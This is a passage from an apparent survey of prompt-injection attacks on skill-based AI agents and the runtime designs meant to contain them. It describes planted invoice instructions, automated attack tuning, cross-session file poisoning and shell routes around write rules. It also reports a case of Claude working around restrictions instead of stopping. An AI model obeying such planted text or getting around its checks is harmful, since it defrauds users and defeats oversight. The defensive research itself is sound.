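Some models already resist most injections. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with attacks placed in files, program output and other material that an agent encounters while working at a command line. In 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, meaning the injected text influenced what the agent did. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes some small and old models, so a developer who chooses a model carefully could get a much lower rate. Ye and colleagues' test of ordinary web injections also suggests that some models resist most attacks.

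Nguyen and colleagues found that safety instructions in the prompt also helped, cutting the average success rate of a set of highly successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Separate classifiers, meant to detect unsafe text before the model acts on it, left the rate at about 44%. The instructions had a much larger effect than the warnings in SKILL-INJECT, perhaps because those warnings had to compete with text in a skill. The instructions also made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

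The model's main advantage, though, is that it can judge what an action is for. A runtime limit can't stop misuse of the actions it allows, such as putting a false account number in the summary. A good model might notice that the invoice contains an instruction addressed to it, leave the number out and warn the clerk. GPT-5.2-Codex did something similar in 10 of the 12 Slack runs. Permission rules can't do this, so even a developer who enforces a strict limit in code has good reason to want a model that resists injection.

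*One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) reports that more capable agents can resist older attacks through skills because they skip unnecessary steps, inspect code before running it and reject unrelated actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models than the ones in these experiments. Those models may resist the same attacks better, but it would be risky to assume so, because higher scores on a general knowledge test were only weakly correlated with lower attack success across the models in INFUSE (−0.28).

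### Attackers can adapt

A benchmark's attacks stay fixed as models improve, but real attackers can adapt. *One Skill, Two Masters* describes how capable agents resist injected text, then introduces an attack designed around that behaviour. *SkillJect* (2026) automates the search for a working attack. One model rewrites a skill's instructions, an agent uses the skill on a task, and another model checks the record of the run to see whether the attack worked. The attacking model uses that feedback to try again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. In the paper's tests, this worked substantially better than simple injections or earlier attacks written by hand.

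Both of these methods alter skills, but the same approach should also work with documents. An attacker who suspects that a company uses a certain agent can install a copy, test different wordings of an invoice on it and send only the one that works best. Such tuning can take little effort. In the coordinator study, descriptions typically needed two or three rounds of revision, with five practice tasks for each type of work and no access to any model's internals.

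Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dziemian and others in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading systems with their defences switched on. Attackers succeeded more than 8,000 times across 41 scenarios. These results suggest that a determined group will find some attack that works on almost any current model, though they don't show that any given attack is likely to work.

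### What a low success rate means over many attempts

Even without adapting, an attacker can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the most resistant model in INFUSE, $p$ is 0.032. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is then 28% in 10 attempts, slightly more than 50% in 22, and 96% in 100. If a future model lowered the rate to one in a thousand, that chance would be about 10% in 100 attempts and about 63% in 1,000. An accounts office may well process a thousand outside invoices in a year, and an attacker can send the same invoice to many offices.

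This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be, because the 3.2% is an average over many different attacks and tasks. The formula holds at one extreme, where every attack works 3.2% of the time. At the other extreme, 3.2% of attacks work every time and the rest never do. Repeating a single attack would then gain nothing, but an attacker who tried different ones would eventually find one that always works, which is worse for the defender.

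SKILL-INJECT allows a rough check of the formula, because Schmotz and colleagues also ran each plainly harmful attack five times, varying the skill, the user's task and the position of the injected text. The table compares the share of attacks that worked at least once with the share the formula predicts from the single-run success rate.

| Model | Success in a single run | Predicted for five runs | Observed over five runs |
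|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 89.8% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 98.4% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The observed five-run figures are lower than predicted for every model, as expected if some attacks are consistently harder than others. The comparison is only approximate because the single-run and five-run figures come from different sets of attacks and different judging models. The five-run figures are still far higher than the single-run rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly two thirds of attacks when the attacker had one try, and over a quarter when the attacker had five.

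If the agent reports the first malicious invoice, the clerk can block the sender, and the attacker may never reach a tenth attempt. GPT-5.2-Codex reported the attack in most of the Slack runs. In INFUSE, however, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so the user probably didn't learn of most of the failed attacks.

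## Controlled experiments with one skill and with several

When a harm requires two skills, removing one prevents nearly all of it, which supports keeping skills apart. However, some models cause little of this harm even with both skills, and others agree to a plainly dangerous request with no skills installed. One skill's output can also reach another skill later, through the context or a shared file.

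### The same task with one skill or both

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 test cases around pairs of skills. Skill A can only look things up. Skill B can change something, such as access permissions, device settings or scheduled jobs. Neither looks harmful alone. The researchers ran each case five times per model in each of five conditions:

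- a control, apparently with neither skill
- A only
- B only
- both skills, with an ordinary task description that doesn't tell the agent to combine them (neutral)
- both skills, with an instruction to find a target with one and act on it with the other (explicit)

An attack counted as successful only if B changed the simulated environment and the change affected the target A had found. No attack succeeded on any model in the control or A-only conditions. The other results were as follows.

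| Model | B only | Both, neutral | Both, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
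| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Most models combined the skills about as often under the neutral wording as when explicitly told to. The two Claude models hardly ever did under the neutral wording, so the second skill added no measurable risk for them. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since GPT-5.5's rate was about eleven times that of GPT-5.4.

Success required A to find a target and B to act on it, so an agent with only A could hardly succeed. The low rates with one skill therefore don't show that such an agent is safe from other kinds of harm. The experiment does show how readily agents combine two skills.

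It also involved no injected text, which matters for the invoice example. An attacker who writes an account number into an invoice has supplied the target, so the agent needs no skill to find one and could send the money with the payment skill alone. The reassuring comparison is therefore with the A-only condition, where the agent's one skill can read but can't pay.

Most pairs of skills are not dangerous. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew pairs from 4,000 public skills and gave the agent a prompt describing only a harmless task. They chose some pairs because their functions could together cause a particular harm, such as a skill that loads passwords and keys from a settings file and one that sends data to a web address. Harm occurred in 17.0% of cases with these pairs and 3.1% with random pairs. A rule against using any two skills together would therefore forbid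 many harmless combinations to stop a few harmful ones.

### A flagged pair is not an observed harm

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common risky pairs of skills are on ClawHub. Their program, SkillReact, searched the text and code of 1,520 skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. The researchers also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together count as possible data theft.

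The program set aside 869 skills that matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs. If $C(s)$ is the set of capabilities found in skill $s$, the program flags skills $s_1$ and $s_2$ when some forbidden combination $F$ satisfies

$$F \subseteq C(s_1) \cup C(s_2).$$

It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. It would also flag a pair made up of the invoice-summary skill, which reads files, and an otherwise harmless skill that posts messages online.

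A pair could be flagged without any agent taking an action. The program also makes many mistakes about capabilities because it matches words as well as code. For example, it can treat a skill's statement that it needs no API keys as evidence that the skill handles credentials. On a sample of 50 skills, its labels agreed only slightly with those from a Claude model (an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

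To correct for this, the researchers examined 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each match, and a single person, who had seen the models' verdicts, made the final judgement. After weighting the sample to represent all the matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). They project that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, although this depends on an assumption about pairs that match several combinations. A confirmed risk means only that both capabilities exist and that the harm could plausibly follow.

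### The host model and the request

Wang, Qian and colleagues then tested some of the flagged pairs on models. They put the text of both skills in the system prompt and directly asked the model to download a script and run it. Each model had nine trials, three on each of three pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six models from other companies answered in text, without tools to run anything. Three complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max complied fully in only one.

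The researchers next tested those six models with a fixed request, changing only the skills in the prompt. With no skills, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials. They complied in 11 or 12 of 18 with either skill alone, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the flagged pair.

This result is evidence that isolation isn't sufficient. The models agreed to download and run a file without a skill, and an agent with a command line could do it without one. The flagged pair didn't appear to increase compliance, but with only three runs per model in each condition, the higher rate without skills doesn't mean that installing skills makes an agent safer.

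The user made the request openly in this control, so it tested whether the models would do something dangerous rather than whether they would resist planted text. In 44 other trials, the instruction was delivered covertly, as injected text or through a file, and no model acted on it. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the true compliance rate could still be as high as about 8%.

In a larger experiment, *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that skills do make harmful behaviour more common. Five fairly small models received harmful requests with and without harmless skills that matched the request, while tools and permissions stayed the same. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action rose from about 43% without skills to 53% with them.

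The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether a skill helps with the harmful request. When Zhang and colleagues supplied random skills instead of matching ones, the rate was 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. The skills in the SkillReact control included one for taking notes, which would not help much with downloading and running a script. In a test on one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from matching skills lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

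This is another reason to withhold the payment skill, which closely matches the attacker's goal. It is also a reason to withhold the payment tool, because agents acted unsafely in 43% of runs even without skills.

### Shared context and files

Skills can affect each other without being active at the same time. In their threat model, Gandhi and colleagues identify three channels between skills: files, environment state (settings that programs on the same machine can read) and the agent's conversation. They also assume that a user's approval of two skills doesn't cover every transfer of data between them.

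In their example, a backup skill and a debugging skill come from different authors. The backup skill copies login keys into an archive in a shared folder. The debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site, on the assumption that they contain only diagnostic information. A malicious web page could get the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would publish the keys. Neither skill is malicious, and the backup skill has finished before the debugging skill starts.

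This is a problem for the looser rule, which allows one active skill at a time. No experiment in this section unloads the first skill before loading the second, so none tests that rule exactly. The closest are the two conditions in which Xie and colleagues gave agents both skills. To succeed, an agent had to find a target with A and then act on it with B. Unloading A between those steps would leave the target's name in the context, so the looser rule would probably prevent few of these attacks.

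In the second experiment, an agent decided whether to install a harmful skill, either with or without an earlier endorsement from a skill that reviews security. On average across five models, the agent installed it in 1.1% of trials without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. With the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the first experiment, installed it in all 401 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in 25% of its trials. Unloading the reviewing skill after it gives its verdict would not remove the verdict from the context.

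A third experiment suggests that some of the influence does not come from combining skills. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and HR. They approved 15.7% of the requests when the context was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it included an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had given strong advice, though not formal authorisation. More than half of the increase occurred without any advice from another skill. A runtime that keeps skills apart would still have to put some description of the task in the context.

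### Sequences of skills

Attackers can also design a sequence in which each skill depends on what the previous one wrote. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* describes attacks that make small changes to several skills, which together cause harm. In one example, the skills process a company's earnings call. The first skill files warnings about the company's finances under regulatory disclosures, the second gives that category little weight, and the third leaves low-weight material out of the final memo. The skills can run one after another, so a rule of one active skill at a time would allow this attack.

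Restoring any one of three altered skills to its original version reduced the attack success rate to between 13% and 18%, compared with an average of 89.4% across the benchmark. Restoring two brought it below 10%. This suggests that limiting an agent to one of the three skills would stop most such attacks. But the researchers had selected attacks that needed every change, so a large drop was almost guaranteed.

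Limiting an agent to two skills would offer much less protection than limiting it to one. In the CompoSkill experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues also varied the number of skills in the harmful sequence. With DeepSeek-V4 on the Nanobot agent, attacks succeeded in 35.2% of runs with two skills and 55.4% with three. The rate then fell as sequences got longer, to 21.8% with six. An intermediate skill can make the harmful step look more routine, for example by formatting stolen data as a report, but each further step is another chance for the sequence to fail.

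The looser rule is better justified when two skills do the same job. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) reports that models followed a single skill's rules almost perfectly. Adding a skill for a different job changed nothing, but adding one for the same job reduced the share of rules followed to 61 or 62% on all seven models tested. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the skills contradicted each other, but the models often followed all the rules specific to one skill and none of those specific to the other. If invoice-summary contained a warning about changed account numbers, loading a second invoice skill could make the agent ignore that warning. To prevent this, the runtime would need to remove the old skill's text as well as its permissions.

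### One skill per task, with files kept

The A-only and B-only conditions correspond to the stricter rule, which fixes one skill for the whole task. The match is full only if the other skill stays unavailable and nothing carries over from an earlier task. In practice, files usually carry over because people want to use the results of one task in the next.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by giving an agent two related tasks, such as summarising customer records and then submitting the summary. The second task started in a new session, with no conversation history, but the agent kept the same working folder. The attacker had altered one skill for each task. The first skill put misleading content in a file, and the second told the agent to rely on it.

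The attack achieved its goal in 64.7% of 1,890 runs on seven models. A stricter measure counted only runs in which the agent used the first altered skill in one session and the second in the next, and the saved file led to the harm. The success rate was then 50.2%, ranging from 35.6% to 61.1% across models. Starting a new session therefore doesn't stop these attacks, but the researchers didn't run the same tasks with a shared conversation or an emptied folder, so it is unknown how much the new session helped.

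These rates probably overstate the danger in the invoice example, where neither skill is malicious and the payment skill contains no instruction to trust a suspicious file. The sessions also didn't enforce a one-skill limit, but the most successful attacks are still relevant to one. Attacks that saved false information succeeded through the file in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for those that saved instructions. If the attacker's account number ended up in the invoice note, as in the earlier example, an agent given a separate payment task could read it and pay the attacker, even though each task used only its assigned skill.

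Liao and colleagues reduced such attacks by recording which skills had influenced each file and showing the agent that record when it opened the file. A separate model also reviewed certain actions before they ran and advised the agent. In three agent setups, these measures lowered the overall attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. The runtime guaranteed that the review took place, but the agent could ignore the advice and take a harmful action anyway.

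## What a runtime can guarantee by design

A runtime can guarantee that planted text never triggers a tool outside the active skill's list, even if the text fools the model completely. This guarantee requires that planted text cannot change the active skill and that the runtime checks every action. Several common features of current agents violate one of these conditions.

### A state machine for one active skill

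Suppose the runtime keeps the name of the active skill in a variable $a$, and a table $T$ lists the tools that each skill permits. Only a few trusted events can change $a$, such as the clerk picking a skill from a menu. In pseudocode:

```
when the user starts a task with skill s:
    a = s

when a trusted event selects skill b:
    a = b

when the model requests tool t with arguments x:
    if t is in T(a):
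        result = run(t, x)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    add result to the model's context
```

The variable holds only one skill name, so two skills can't be active at once. Deleting the second block enforces the stricter rule that the skill stays fixed for the whole task.

The guarantee has two premises:

1. Only trusted events change $a$ or $T$.
2. Every effect that the agent has on the outside world passes through the check.

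Given these, every tool that runs is in $T(a)$ for the skill $a$ active at that moment, and only trusted events determine which skill is active. The proof is by induction on the number of events. At the start, no tool has run and the user has chosen $a$. Now suppose the claim holds after $n$ events. If the next event is trusted, it may change $a$, but it runs no tool. If it is a request from the model, it does not change $a$, and the runtime runs the requested tool only if that tool is in $T(a)$. Either way, the claim holds after $n+1$ events.

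(The argument treats a check and the call that follows it as a single event. If an agent runs calls in parallel and a switch arrives between the two, a tool could run under the wrong skill.)

The proof holds whatever requests the model makes. Planted text can only influence those requests, so it can't cause a call outside $T(a)$. A developer can therefore assume that the attacker controls the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for a system in which agents act by writing code. Its trusted components are the compiler, the library that defines what the code may do, the runtime and, optionally, a local model that handles classified material. The main model, all the code it writes and everything the agent reads are untrusted. Listing the trusted components is useful because a bug in any of them can void the proof.

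In the invoice example, $T(\text{invoice-summary})$ contains the file reader and the tool for saving a note. If the planted text makes the model request the payment tool, the runtime rejects the call. If the model then requests the payment skill, $a$ stays the same, so a second attempt to pay also fails. In-scope misuse remains possible because the proof limits which tools run but not their arguments.

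Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, states a theorem of the same kind with finer permissions. A capability there is a pair $(r, \ell)$ of a resource, such as the file system, and an access level: none, read, write or admin. Each skill $s$ declares a set of capabilities $Cap_D(s)$. An action that needs level $\ell$ on resource $r$ may go ahead only if

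$$\exists\, (r, \ell') \in Cap_D(s) \ \text{ with } \ \ell \sqsubseteq \ell',$$

that is, only if the skill has declared at least that level for that resource.

The theorem has a static version and a runtime version. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, implements the static version by analysing a skill's code before installation. If the analysis finds no violation, no operation in that code exceeds what the skill declared. The runtime version would cover every action during execution, but it only specifies what a future sandbox must do. Stopping the invoice attack requires the runtime version, because the request to pay comes from the model and isn't in any skill's code.

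The static version also depends on how closely its model of a skill matches the actual skill. On a benchmark of 540 skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify raised no false alarms but, judging by its reported scores, missed about 20 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj notes that code that builds URLs or shell commands as it runs may need to be checked at runtime instead.

### Where the premises fail

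Most of the products described earlier let the model activate skills. A request from the model can then change $a$, and planted text can prompt the request. A weaker guarantee survives. Let $R(a)$ be the set of skills that the model can reach from $a$ through its own requests, including $a$ itself. Planted text can then cause only calls in

$$\bigcup_{s \in R(a)} T(s).$$

If the model has an unrestricted tool for loading skills, $R(a)$ contains every installed skill, and the union of their tools includes the payment tool. An attacker can then steal money even if the runtime keeps exactly one skill active at every moment.

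Bhardwaj's rule for delegation offers a way out. A skill may hand work only to a skill whose declared capabilities are a subset of its own:

$$Cap_D(s_{\text{child}}) \subseteq Cap_D(s_{\text{parent}}).$$

Authority can then only shrink along a chain of skills of any length. Invoice-summary could call a skill that formats dates, but never the payment skill. This rule would make it safe for the model to load skills by itself, and would also deal with subagents that start with fresh permissions. However, the model could never start work that needs more authority than its current skill has, even when the clerk would want it to.

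*SkillGuard* (2026), by contrast, registers a skill's permissions when the skill loads and checks each tool call against the session's list of permissions. If injected text caused the payment skill to load, that skill's permissions would apparently be added to the list. As a safeguard, SkillGuard refers dangerous permissions to the user, along with any that no skill has declared.

If $T(a)$ includes a general shell, the proof still holds but guarantees almost nothing, because the skill can use nearly all of its ambient authority. Xia and colleagues found a small example of this gap in Deep Agents, an open-source agent runtime. They set a rule that denied writes to a protected file, and they replaced the model with a program that proposed fixed actions, so the outcome depended only on the runtime. The rule stopped the file-editing tool, but a helper script run from the shell overwrote the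 file.

They then made every shell command wait for approval. Rejecting the harmful command protected the file, and approving the legitimate one still let the skill produce its report. The skill's allowed-tools line had no effect with or without the approval step, because Deep Agents copies the line into the prompt but doesn't apply it to permissions.

A file reader can open the payment skill's SKILL.md without activating the skill. The theorem still holds because $T(a)$ hasn't changed, so the model has the payment procedure but no payment tool. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the context contains only one skill's *instructions*, which a developer may also want.

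The invoice's text is more dangerous because it stays in the context after a switch. Suppose the clerk later picks the payment skill in the same conversation to pay a different supplier. If the model then follows the attacker's instruction, the call passes the check, because the payment tool is now in $T(a)$. Planted text can therefore lead the model to call the tools of any skill that the user activates later in the conversation.

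An agent with access to files may also be able to edit the table $T$. It could add the payment tool to invoice-summary's list and then make a payment that passes the check. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a design meant to prevent this. The runtime loads all its skills before it reads any outside input, then freezes the set for the session. An operator can keep the approval rules in a file that the model can't reach. If the agent tries to change a loaded skill, the runtime records the attempt and prompts for a decision. A changed skill must pass verification again before the next session.

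A runtime should check every route because an agent blocked on one may try another. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### What each building block guarantees

Developers can build something close to the state machine from five mechanisms. They overlap less than they seem to.

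| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding tools | The model's tool list omits the tool | A request for the tool by name, unless the runtime also refuses it |
| Checking calls | No tool outside $T(a)$ runs | Harmful arguments, and routes that skip the check |
| A fresh context for each skill | The next skill starts without the old conversation | Files and summaries that carry text across |
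| An operating-system sandbox | Programs stay within permitted files and network addresses, whichever command started them | Harm through permitted addresses, and tools that run outside the sandbox |
| A plan fixed before reading | Untrusted data can't add a step | Arguments to planned steps, and choices between planned branches |

*Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both hides tools and checks the agent's progress within a single skill. Its runtime, FairyClaw, turns a skill into a program with phases. In the paper's code-repair skill, the model at first sees only a tool for collecting evidence of the bug. Once that tool returns evidence, the program moves to the next phase and shows the patching tool. After a successful patch, only the verification tool is visible. If verification fails, the agent goes back to patching, and it can't finish until verification passes.

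One hook filters the tool list before each call to the model, and another inspects each tool call before it runs. The second hook is needed because a model can generate a call to a tool that isn't on the filtered list. This hook also rejects some bad arguments, such as a patch to a protected file.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested FairyClaw on 75 ordinary tasks and ran no attacks. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.746, about the same as the best of the five other agents (0.744), and used 46,800 tokens per task, compared with 80,400 to 108,900 for the others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked fourth of six on score but still used few tokens. Fixed phases therefore seem compatible with useful work, at least in this system. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test a version of FairyClaw without fixed phases, so it is hard to know what the phases contributed.

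A fresh context helps most when the runtime also restricts what comes back from it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email the information to the accounting department. An agent that reads all the files itself could come across an instruction in one of them to send other files to an attacker. In the paper's design, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file will be counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

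The accounts office could do something similar by having the reading model return only an amount, a date and a supplier chosen from a list. The attacker could still falsify the amount, but a numeric field can't carry an instruction. A fresh context gives much less protection when the clerk wants a written summary, because free prose can contain instructions.

Sandboxing is the usual answer to the shell problem, because the operating system applies its limits to every program the shell starts. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) applies a related idea to the network by routing every outbound connection through a proxy the agent doesn't control. Before a run, the host fixes a contract that names a recipient, a test the sent object must pass, and a maximum amount. *RuntimeTickets* assumes that the attacker wrote the whole skill, so the host can't trust the skill's text to describe what it should send. The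 keys used to issue permissions stay outside the agent's container.

Both kinds of boundary apply the same limits to every skill unless the runtime changes their settings at each switch. If the sandbox allows connections to the bank's address because the payment skill needs them, a shell command run under invoice-summary can connect to it too. A payment tool that runs on a remote server is outside the sandbox, so the check on tool calls is still necessary.

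Fixing the plan first comes closest to the proof above. Under this approach, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. The runtime then carries out that list and nothing else. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others, does this with code. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the trusted request into a program, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted text but has no power to change the program. The privileged model never sees the values that the program produces. For the clerk's request, the program might be:

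```
text = read_file("invoice.pdf")
note = quarantined_model("supplier, amount, due date", text)
save_note(note)
```

No line makes a payment, and nothing in the invoice can add one that does. In effect, the privileged model has written a $T$ for this task alone and fixed the order in which the tools run. This is stricter than a skill's tool list, which allows any listed tool at any time.

If the clerk had asked the agent to summarise and pay the invoice, the program would contain a payment step, and the account number would come from the invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. An attacker who hides an instruction in the calendar can change the body of the email however they like, but can't change the recipient.

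Programs with branches have a further weakness, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. Suppose a plan pays an invoice immediately if it is overdue and waits otherwise. An attacker can trigger immediate payment without changing the plan, just by making the invoice look overdue.

Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If the clerk asks the agent to do whatever a supplier requests in an email, the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, and a planner that can't read the text can't list them. SPA describes another failure in ACE, a system that first invents abstract tools from the user's request and later matches them to installed ones. ACE can't proceed when no installed tool matches, or when the request lacks the detail needed to define an abstract tool.

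To protect arguments as well, a runtime can label data by its source and refuse to pass untrusted data to sensitive tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses the limits of proofs about such labels. FIDES, one system of this type, has a theorem that attackers' data can't influence what it shouldn't. The theorem covers only one agent loop, whose control structure is fixed though its tools can vary, so it doesn't apply to an agent that writes and runs arbitrary code. The state-machine proof has the same restriction, because such code runs outside the loop.

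Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle than single-skill activation. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be *impossible* for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The single-skill rule meets this standard only if an attacker could do no harm with the tools in the active skill. If a payment skill reads the supplier's invoice itself, for example, instructions injected into the invoice could still trigger a harmful payment, even when $T(a)$ is perfectly enforced.

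### Hats, capabilities and roles

This security problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

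"The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler that had authority from both its user and its own licence, but could not specify which one it was using for a given file. An agent with a payment tool is in the same position when it reads an invoice, because it has the clerk's authority to pay but is acting on text written by a stranger.

Tymshare's repair resembles skill activation. The engineers added a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the user's authority, the attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and others had kinds of authority that didn't involve files. Hardy concluded that switching hats was the wrong fix.

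He preferred capabilities, which he had heard of earlier. Later writers trace the idea to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965). A capability is a reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it, and a program can't forge one. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file and would receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler, and the compiler would receive no file names that it could confuse.

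A weakness of skill activation is that it gives the agent the same authority for everything it does while the skill is active. In a capability design, the clerk would instead give the agent references to one invoice and one blank note. For a payment, the reference might permit a transfer only to a single known supplier, so an attacker could not redirect the money by putting a different account number in the invoice. This control is finer than a limit on skills, but somebody has to choose the references for each task.

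Role-based access control is a closer precedent for the rule that only one skill may be active. It gives permissions to roles, such as cashier, and assigns people to the roles. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) let a user activate only some of their roles for a session, so a powerful role can stay off until it is needed. The session has the combined permissions of all its active roles. The paper also separates administrative permissions, which change the roles themselves, from ordinary ones. An agent that can rewrite its own tool list lacks this separation.

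*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines a rule of dynamic separation of duty as a pair $(rs, n)$, where $rs$ is a set of roles and $n$ is at least 2. No session may have $n$ or more roles from $rs$ active. If skills are treated as roles, single-skill activation is the extreme case in which $rs$ contains every skill and $n$ is 2. A developer could instead choose a small $rs$, such as the skills that read outside documents and the skills that move money. The experiments described earlier suggest that most pairs of skills are harmless together, so the smaller set would prevent the worrying combinations while restricting the agent less.

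The proposed standard's basic model rules out the extreme case because it requires that users can exercise several roles at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues concede that this requirement may be too strong. It seems right to them for an organisation with hundreds or thousands of roles, but perhaps not for one with tens. An agent with a few dozen skills is at the small end of that range.

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes an early design, Baldwin's Named Protection Domains, that allowed a user only one active role at a time. Each role, called a domain, grouped database privileges and could contain other domains, so an administrator could make the active domain as broad as they liked. Skills have the same loophole. A company that finds switching tedious could write one large accounts skill that both reads invoices and pays them, and the runtime would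 still report a single active skill.

Simon and Zurko also explain why taking turns may not be enough. Simple dynamic separation forbids a person to hold two roles at the same time but lets them use one after the other. Their history-based version forbids anyone to perform every step of a business task on the same object. Under such a rule, an agent that had summarised an invoice could later pay other invoices, but not that one. The runtime would need to record which agent had handled which document and keep that record after the session ended. It would also have to treat two sessions that share files as the same agent, because of the cross-session attacks described earlier.

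They thought the strictest version, in which nobody may ever hold both roles, was too rigid for human organisations, because people often have good reasons to do both jobs. It may suit software better, because a company can run a second agent with different skills installed more easily than it can hire a second clerk to pay invoices.

### Who may authorise a switch

Sandhu and colleagues' basic model leaves activation to the discretion of the user, whom they define as a human being. They mention that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots" but set this aside for simplicity. When a model activates its own skills, it exercises that discretion while also reading the attacker's text. To restore the proof's first premise, a developer has to take the final decision away from the model. Xia and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent proposes a skill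 and the system decides whether to allow it. The premise can then hold even if the attacker controls the proposal, provided that the system's decision doesn't depend on the attacker's text.

The user is the obvious person to approve a skill switch, but people get tired of being asked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded users approve unsafe actions, and Metere expects operators to eventually approve everything. Approving switches should be less tiring than approving every tool call, since switches are rarer. If the agent writes the approval request, planted text can influence the explanation, for example by making it claim that the payment skill is needed to "confirm the supplier's details". A request written by the runtime, with the new skill's name and the tools it would add, is harder to corrupt.

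Metere's way of reducing approval prompts makes the switch more important. In that design, an unverified skill needs a person's approval for every irreversible action. Once an authorised reviewer has vouched for a skill, the runtime automatically approves the actions on its declared list. A reviewed skill that declares payments could therefore make them without a person's approval, and choosing that skill might be the clerk's last decision before the money leaves. Metere is inconsistent about undeclared actions. The gate denies them outright in one passage but may refer them to a person in another. If a person can approve them, that approval is one more trusted event that widens $T(a)$.

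A fixed transition table controls skill changes without requiring a person to approve them. The developer lists in advance which skill may follow which, and under what conditions. Planted text can trigger a listed transition but can't add one, so the developer's table determines the set $R(a)$. For example, a table might allow invoice-summary to lead to a filing skill but let only the clerk start payment.

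The conditions need as much care as the list. In Formal Skill, the program changes phase according to tool results, which an attacker may control. A misleading log file could move the repair skill from collecting evidence to patching. That does little harm when the phases belong to one skill, but it could be serious if tool results also triggered switches between skills. For example, if payment became available as soon as the agent had saved a summary, an attacker would only have to wait for the agent to save one.

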